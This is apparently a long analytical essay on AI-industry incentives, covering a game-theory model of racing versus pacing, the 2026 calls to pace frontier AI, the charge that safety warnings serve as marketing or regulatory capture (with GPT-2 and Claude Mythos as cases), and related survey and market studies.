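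Continuing to race is therefore weak evidence about what a company believes. A company may race because it thinks the hazard is low, because it knows the hazard is high but puts profit first, or because it would gladly slow down but expects its rivals not to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's actions also have no effect on the rival's top speed. A real leader shows others what is possible and attracts money, as Amodei concedes, so slowing down alone would probably slow the frontier somewhat. The argument that slowing down alone is futile is therefore probably a little overstated, and it serves the interests of the companies that use it.

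### Hidden models

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead it can keep.

The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is higher. At a hazard of 0.15 in the example above, pacing continues as long as internal models become known within about 1.8 years. At 0.11, just over the cutoff, the limit is four months. Firms that can't see each other's work may race even when the hazard is very high, because each may assume that the other is racing and conclude that slowing down would achieve nothing.

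Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest without such information. The results differ because of what the teams can do with it. In a race where each team chooses once, knowing that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to take more risk. In a contest that lasts for years, a firm can also use the information to check that its rival is keeping its word, and can start racing again if it isn't. Today's frontier companies are much closer to the second situation. But transparency about capabilities could still backfire if the companies had no understanding that they would hold back, since they would then learn only how close the race was.

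### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 fits the assurance game well. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, the company's Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its conditions were that the other leading companies take part and that there be a credible way to show they had slowed down. A firm in the middle region needs both before pacing makes sense. But a company that wanted to sound responsible with no risk of having to stop would ask for the same things.

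Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, took the second view. He told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". He also put the chance of any slowdown at zero, partly because "Elon Musk would never slow down". But if he was right about Musk, even a genuine call could have failed to bring about a slowdown.

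The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July and describes the same trap, with every company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and did not call for a halt. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies after it was published.

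*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the early support for the statement, and by mid-September 1,386 people had signed it. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, so the statement was not simply a protest by junior staff against their bosses. Some signatories used language much stronger than the statement's. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to leave unilaterally.

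John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Companies in an assurance game need it because a company that wants to slow down will keep racing if it thinks it is the only one. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the US government.

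On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leaders of three competitors endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, endorsed it first, saying "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

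In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but he later changed his mind. The models of that time, he wrote, couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that today's models are full of useful evidence about what goes wrong, and he believed that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

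In the model's terms, Amodei thinks that safety research now gains more from each month of delay (a higher *g*) and that the swarm incident and faster progress have revealed a higher hazard. Both changes favour pacing. A selfish executive who learned the same facts would also become keener on pacing, so Amodei's change of mind is poor evidence that he is selfless. It is also poor evidence of hypocrisy, because someone can sensibly oppose a slowdown in 2023 and want one in 2026.

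Each of his three steps also addresses an obstacle in the model. Embedded evaluators, the one step that Anthropic promised to take alone, would shorten the time that progress stays hidden. Limits agreed among companies in democratic countries would be the joint slowdown itself. Agreements with authoritarian governments would cover the remaining rivals. But if only one company admits evaluators, its rivals can check that it is pacing itself while it can't check them. Altman's promise therefore mattered more than a polite endorsement, if OpenAI kept it.

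Amodei wrote that unless China also slowed down, companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader willingly lets its rival catch up because the rival will then pace itself too, but Amodei doesn't expect this of China without an agreement.

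### "Then slow down"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it, according to Berkowitz. If they refused, he wrote, their call would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in the companies' favour, or "an election-season psyop".

This test of sincerity is too strict. In the middle region, a firm that would sincerely prefer a joint slowdown still races when it expects its rivals to race, so refusing to slow down doesn't show that it is insincere. Sacks also undercut his own test. Berkowitz reports that Sacks was one of several Silicon Valley figures who spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If it would, even a sincere company has a good reason to turn down the dare.

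But Sacks was challenging two companies at once, and their leaders had just agreed in public, so the excuse that nobody else would slow down was weaker that weekend than it had ever been. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back without a law or contract because they watch each other and each knows that cheating would restart the race. The two companies could have tried something similar, at least for a few weeks at a time, and learned whether it worked.

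AI companies have some reason to be wary of agreeing to slow down. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which bars companies from restricting competition. Felstead (2026) pointed this out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, soon after Anthropic's June proposal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The legal worry is reasonable for formal agreements on speed, but it is a poor reason for a company to keep its own progress secret or to avoid saying how much it would slow down if others did the same.

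Sacks thought the companies should slow down and ask for nothing in return. He wants product liability to discipline AI companies, instead of government approval of models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The threat of damages can make a company more careful about ordinary accidents, but it adds little in the case the warnings are about, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms below the cutoff race even though the disaster would already take all their future profits.

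In November Anthropic partly met the dare. Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. He also promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever concluded that it couldn't do so safely. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. A self-imposed limit is better evidence of sincerity than another essay, but how much better depends on how often it delays something Anthropic wants to do.

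### Whether self-interest can support caution

Karpf doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, but he thinks the problem is more basic than coordination. He thinks the mistake is trusting the AI industry to regulate itself, and he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Fudenberg and Koh's results are more hopeful than this in one respect. The firms in their model have no good intentions to warp, but they can still sustain a slowdown when the hazard is high enough, because a disaster would cost them their profits. In that range, concern about the danger and self-interest both favor slowing down. Karpf is right below the cutoff, where a company that pursues profit will race through dangers that no outsider would accept, and its leaders will have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the hazard is lower than it is. The model assumes that both firms know the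 hazard, but real companies have to estimate it, and their estimates affect how much money they make.

Karpf's most useful objection is about the evaluators' independence. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit them only because governments force them to, and he expects voluntary arrangements to look more like the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud it failed to stop. He says evaluators won't be independent if AI companies' investors fund their salaries, and that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will soon apply for jobs at those companies. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example.

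This matters because the rest of the plan depends on evaluators reporting secret progress. If they miss or excuse it, rivals must again guess how far along each other's models are, and pacing becomes as fragile as it was with hidden models. Companies have one selfish reason to want honest evaluators, since each needs a trustworthy report on the others. The incentive to be lenient is therefore strongest where Anthropic's evaluators report only to Anthropic, and weaker where they also report to OpenAI and Google. A legal requirement would help in both cases, and Amodei asks governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

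### Would a slowdown freeze the leader's advantage?

Other critics think a slowdown would keep the leading companies in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. Anthropic is an obvious target of this suspicion. By September 2026 it was ahead of OpenAI and about to sell shares, which gave it good reason to favor a rule that would preserve its lead.

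In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both pace. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold at a capability of 10 and the follower is at 8. With the numbers used above, the leader initially earns about five times as much as the follower. The leader advances at 0.5 a year and the follower at 1, so the gap closes in four years, after which they earn the same.

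A company in the lead should therefore be harder to persuade to slow down than one that is level with its rival. In this example, the leader would rather keep racing until the hazard reaches about 0.2, twice the cutoff for level firms. If Anthropic asked for a slowdown of this kind, it would be offering to give up its lead, which would be strong evidence that it took the danger seriously.

A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would work differently from the slowdown in the model. If both firms advance at 0.5 a year, the gap stays at 2, so the leader gets the safety benefit and still earns five times as much as its rival for as long as the limit lasts. Critics who say that a slowdown freezes the leader's advantage are right about this kind of limit, but not about the model's slowdown.

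Amodei's wording suggests something closer to the equal limit. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he wants them to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman's and Musk's support is some evidence against the most cynical reading, since companies that are behind have the most to lose from a freeze. But they endorsed a general idea on social media, hours after it appeared, and could still oppose any particular limit.

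Whether followers could catch up with Anthropic would depend largely on how long the checks took for different models. If evaluators spent months on a model more capable than any before it, but only days on one that matched what a rival had already released safely, followers could catch up while the frontier slowed. If every new model had to wait equally long, Anthropic would keep its lead.

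## How a warning can advertise a product

A company in the AI race needs customers and investors, and critics argue that its warnings help attract them. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, since a weak model couldn't do much harm. Buyers can't easily check the claim, especially if the company cites the danger as its reason for withholding the model. Journalists give the claim free publicity because a company warning against its own product is more newsworthy than one praising it. The warning also makes the company look like a responsible supplier that spotted the problem and knows how to handle it.

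Optimistic claims also imply that an AI is powerful. An AI that could cure cancer would be at least as impressive as one that could hack a bank. A warning is therefore the better advertisement only if it is more believable or attracts more attention. Both may well be true, because people don't expect a company to criticize its own product.

### From "criti-hype" to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim, defines it as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about a technology. For instance, someone who warns that emotion-reading software will manipulate whole populations assumes that the software can read emotions, and so helps the vendor advertise it.

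Vinsel's term, criti-hype, described critics, who usually gain little from the exaggeration, but others soon applied it to the companies. Vice introduced a podcast episode on criti-hype by saying that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". In 2023 New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Musk and Bankman-Fried had promoted both the hype and the panic, though it said the two men "might actually believe it, too".

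Critics in 2026 are less generous. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In June, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders.

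The first half of Newport's dilemma has the same weakness as Sacks's dare, because a sincere company may expect its rivals to carry on without it. The comparison with Ford also leaves out why the charge of marketing is plausible. Danger helps to sell a product only when it comes from the quality that buyers want. Skill at hacking, or at building better AI, makes a model more valuable as well as more dangerous. A truck that catches fire is a worse truck, so no carmaker would advertise it that way. One of Newport's readers objected that oil companies hid what they knew about climate change, but they had every reason to, because warming the planet doesn't make petrol a better fuel.

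If the marketing explanation is right, companies will therefore talk freely about dangers that make their products sound impressive and much less about those that make them sound shoddy, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. Critics in the BBC article made a similar complaint, saying that talk of saving humanity distracts people from the industry's environmental damage and its exploitation of workers.

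### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more fluently than any earlier language model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose listed authors include Dario and Daniela Amodei, explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version, and not the full model, its training data or its training code, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The post ended its discussion of policy with a job advertisement for people "excited about working on cutting-edge language models".

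The argument over GPT-2 was much like today's, although the feared harm was disinformation rather than extinction. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate media hype. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demonstration, which made the suspicion worse.

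Howard was undecided. GPT-2's predecessor had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so he estimated that 80 chips could train a copy in a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with the inevitable mistakes. A foreign power planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford that, but many of the small groups that might build defences couldn't. On the other hand, secrecy would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. He also thought the academics were wrong to call the model nothing special, because every layperson he had spoken to about it was amazed.

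OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from the three larger versions:

| Release in 2019 | Adjustable numbers in the model | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

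One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the final version of GPT-2 was that its text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. In November, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI thought staged release was worth repeating.

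OpenAI later played down its fears about GPT-2. In 2025 it wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led the company's policy research, replied that no part of the decision was based on that idea, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care. He suspected the company of rewriting history to make caution look alarmist. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear "a misplaced worry" but said it had led OpenAI to release models in steps and learn from each one.

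GPT-2 is stronger evidence that a warning can bring publicity than that OpenAI gave the warning to get it. The secrecy made a research model famous. But OpenAI had no language model on sale, was open about its doubts, and released the full model within nine months. It did want to hire people, which fame makes easier. Outsiders could also check the warning fairly quickly, since building a copy of the model cost about as much as a researcher's salary.

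### Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic kept for selected customers

Outsiders had no such option in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it said was too dangerous to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

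Anthropic offered the model for defensive use to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos could work as advertising because the danger was also the selling point, most outsiders couldn't try the model, and Anthropic appeared as the careful supplier. It also brought publicity that a company couldn't buy. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. Altman called Anthropic's warning "fear-based marketing". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report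 on Mythos?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" with a model that others couldn't evaluate. Even Rob Wiblin, a sympathetic commentator, put himself at "50/50" on the question in the title of his *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, after critics said that his own video had been too alarmist.

Anthropic did give outsiders some ways to check its claims. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published cryptographic hashes, which reveal nothing about a flaw but let anyone confirm later that Anthropic already knew of it. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that nobody was defending, Mythos completed every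 step in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack (exploit development). Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they relied on results for an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

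Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch still concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

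Mosk's study, published in November, compares Glasswing firms with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, about 36 more per firm each month, and took no longer to fix them. Attackers exploited no more of these firms' flaws than before, even though many more were public. These results are impressive, but they don't answer Epoch's question about budgets, because the Glasswing firms received free usage along with the model.

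Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos was a large advance in building attacks, and the programme helped defenders. Whether it was also a large advance in finding flaws is unproven. Bender's complaint about unsubstantiated claims fits this case poorly, but Altman's is harder to dismiss because an accurate claim can still be excellent marketing.

### What the marketing explanation predicts

If fear helps sell AI, we would expect every company that sells AI to use it. Meta and the French company Mistral mostly haven't, and LeCun regularly ridiculed the fears while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing explanation, but companies often advertise similar products in different ways. Meta and Mistral became known for models that anyone could download, and they could hardly describe such a model as too dangerous to release. A subtler version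 of the explanation predicts warnings mainly from companies that don't offer their models for download. But we would expect the same pattern if the warnings were sincere, since people who think a model is dangerous are less likely to give it away.

If warnings are marketing, they should also peak when companies need money. The record is mixed. In October 2024, when Anthropic was raising funds, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the benefits powerful AI could bring. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's share sale, he published his call for pacing. The 2024 essay weakens the marketing explanation, because if hopeful essays also attract investors, marketing alone doesn't explain why a company would choose to publish warnings.

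Another test of timing is whether a warning comes just before a product launch. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that on 2 September 2026, with OpenAI's Astra model due any day, Altman said that far more capable models were coming and would be "sobering for everybody". He added, "Take our word for it." Nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim of danger and power, and he had himself accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in the spring. But companies learn how dangerous a new model is shortly before they release it, so honest warnings would also cluster around launches. A warning would be most suspicious if it accompanied a funding round and followed no new model, incident or discovery. Amodei's September essay doesn't fit that description, because it followed the swarm incident and a period of unusually fast progress.

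The marketing explanation also implies that danger attracts customers. We can't tell from sales of Mythos whether the warning increased demand, because the skill that makes such a model dangerous also makes it useful. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 150 more. By October Anthropic had a three-tier programme for security professionals who wanted the company's strongest models with fewer blocks on hacking. These customers wanted a tool that finds and tests flaws, and Mosk's figures suggest that they got one.

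A warning about a model's hacking ability also creates demand for the model, because defenders will want it before attackers have something similar. Subscribing to a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from human extinction, so the demand for Mythos is weak evidence that extinction warnings bring in customers.

### What experiments and markets show

No published experiment or market study seems to have tested directly whether a company's warnings raise its sales, its valuation or the public's opinion of its products' abilities. The closest experiment is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), who were mainly studying the effect of describing AI in human terms. To check that reading could change people's minds at all, they gave one group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One excerpt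 compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 US residents whose answers counted filled in a questionnaire before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse had a factor of about 147,000, and the evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing had a factor of 37. But on a combined measure of whether AI will match or replace human workers and whether people would prefer it to them, the data were seven times more probable if readers' views had not changed than if they had.

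If danger implied power in readers' minds, that last measure should have risen. It didn't, which is weak evidence against the mechanism. The combined measure mixes what people think AI will be able to do with what they want it to do, and a frightened reader might raise the first answer and lower the second. The separate questions gave inconclusive results. Hou and colleagues also didn't compare this group with people who had read something else, so they can't rule out that answering twice changed some answers. And the readers were members of the public reading articles about AI in general, whereas the marketing charge is about buyers and investors hearing from a particular company.

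Warnings about a product's defects, rather than its power, seem to put people off. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label that disclosed the flattery and its effects lowered their rating of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations and their wish to use it again by 0.11. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that a warning can advertise a product only if the danger it describes is impressive.

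Studies of share prices are even less direct. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of leading models and finds that, around those dates, shares that usually move with AI did better than shares that don't. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at AI news from early 2026, including announcements by Anthropic. Around the most important event, share prices fell most for companies whose revenue the new tools threatened. Investors evidently care about what AI can do and which businesses it will damage. Neither study separates a warning from the product news around it.

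In a better experiment, researchers would show security managers the same test results for a model, add a warning from its maker to half the copies, and ask how much each manager would pay for the model.

### The cost of frightening people

Even if a warning increases sales, the fear it creates may hurt the public's view of AI. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, the critics Blix and Glimmer argue that claims about AI replacing workers advertise AI to investors and employers, who might save on wages. Workers hear the same claims as a threat. Warnings of catastrophe could similarly impress the people who buy AI for large companies while alarming voters.

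Public fear of AI hurts the industry politically. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in surveys that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it. People who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulation. A warning might therefore help a company politically if it increased trust in the company by more than it increased fear of the technology. The results from Hou and colleagues make this seem less likely, because their readers lost confidence in safety testing, which is much of what a responsible supplier has to offer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) reported that a wave of viral videos about AI's dangers could create problems for the political groups that Silicon Valley funds to keep regulation light.

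However, a company may risk relatively little by warning of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, and harm to jobs and children was the strongest. A cynical company would therefore benefit from talking about extinction, which makes headlines but moves few people to act.

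Very small effects could determine whether a warning makes money for a company's shareholders. If a warning had raised the price in Anthropic's share sale by 1%, the same shares would have brought in about $800 million more. But if a ban on more advanced AI would make the company worthless, a warning that made a ban one percentage point more likely would cancel that gain for shareholders. No existing study could detect an effect of that size in either direction.

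## How a warning can shape regulation in a company's favour

Frightened voters also ask for laws, and a costly law can help a large company if it costs competitors even more. Some critics suspect that AI companies issue warnings to get such laws. Others suspect nearly the reverse, that talk of extinction keeps legislators busy with a distant danger so that companies escape rules on the harm AI already does, such as making biased decisions, worsening people's working conditions and copying authors' work without permission. To judge either suspicion, we need to know which rules each company asked for or opposed, and who would have paid to comply with them.

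### Bootleggers and Baptists

The first suspicion is usually named after Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to fight the costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get those regulations scrapped.

Yandle explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists argue publicly for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors close for the day. Yandle's oldest example is from the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

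The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol, or that anybody is lying. It is harder to apply to AI because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger.

Economists call the bootleggers' method "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on safety staff, tests and paperwork. This expense is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. If both companies made a profit of 10% of revenue before the law, the large company's profit falls from $5 billion to $4.98 billion, while the small company's $10 million profit becomes a $10 million loss.

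If the small company closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large company gains $10 million in profit, half of what the law costs it. It recovers the full cost once it has made $200 million in extra sales, or 0.4% of its revenue. A large company could therefore profit from such a law even if the law drove out only a few small competitors.

An exemption for small companies changes who bears the cost of a law. If compliance costs $20 million and the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, a company with $100 million in revenue pays nothing. A company just over the threshold pays about 4% of its revenue, so the burden is heaviest for medium-sized companies that are growing. If a large company was already spending the $20 million voluntarily, the law costs it nothing extra, but any covered competitor that wasn't has to catch up.

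### The charge against AI companies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers are companies that would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), he expanded on the comparison in a podcast sponsored by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so Andreessen has a financial interest in opposing such regulation.

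Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made a similar charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors. He added another kind of bootlegger, the entrepreneur who sells help complying with the new rules. But Ng also said that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

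In October 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

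A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to damage them. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover start-ups that train their own models to compete for Claude's customers, which are the ones a bootlegger would want to stop.

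Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said a regulator for AI would work like a "DMV", the American office where drivers queue for licences. But a law can favour large companies and still be worth having. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, accepted that big companies probably comply more easily, as restaurant chains do with food-safety rules. He noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks diners are better off with the rules.

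### Models that anyone can download

The charge is especially strong in the case of open-weights models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can download and run the model. A closed company, which keeps its model on its own computers, can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. The maker of an open-weights model can't do any of this to other people's copies. A law that requires monitoring or an off switch might therefore cost a closed company some money but make an open-weights company's business impossible. Open-weights models also limit what closed companies can charge, so closed companies would gain if those models disappeared.

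This worry drove much of the opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Local News Matters (2024) reported that the industry thought the bill would endanger open-source AI and start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" in its *Request for Veto* (2024). By then, legislators had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers still feared liability for what other people did with a published model.

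However, a rule that burdens some developers more than others doesn't prove regulatory capture, because some developers' practices may be more dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would be riskier than renting out access to it, since a published model couldn't be recalled. A legislator worried about that risk might write the same rule as a company trying to hold back its competitors.

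In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei said that rules should leave room for open-weights models, and he supported testing them once they get close to the frontier. Most open-weights models would not need testing under this approach, but the ones that compete most directly with Anthropic would, so even this moderate position is consistent with both sincere concern and commercial self-interest.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

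AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, published a full version of the distraction claim in April 2026. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a 1953 meeting where American tobacco executives decided to ask for more research instead of directly disputing the evidence against smoking. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new method, talking about future catastrophes to make present harms look small and to make it seem that only the makers of AI can control it.

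Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of that year's extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the US. A few months later, according to him, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

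This sequence is consistent with the warnings having distracted her, but it doesn't show that they changed her mind about the Act. ChatGPT had also come out between the earlier documents and her speech, which gave officials a separate reason to think about more powerful AI. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that the companies more probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

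The claim assumes that people who worry more about extinction worry less about everything else. Bristow and colleagues say the two camps dispute how far attention and money are "zero sum". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the assumption on the public with three survey experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

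In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics. People in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. Those in the third rated all three.

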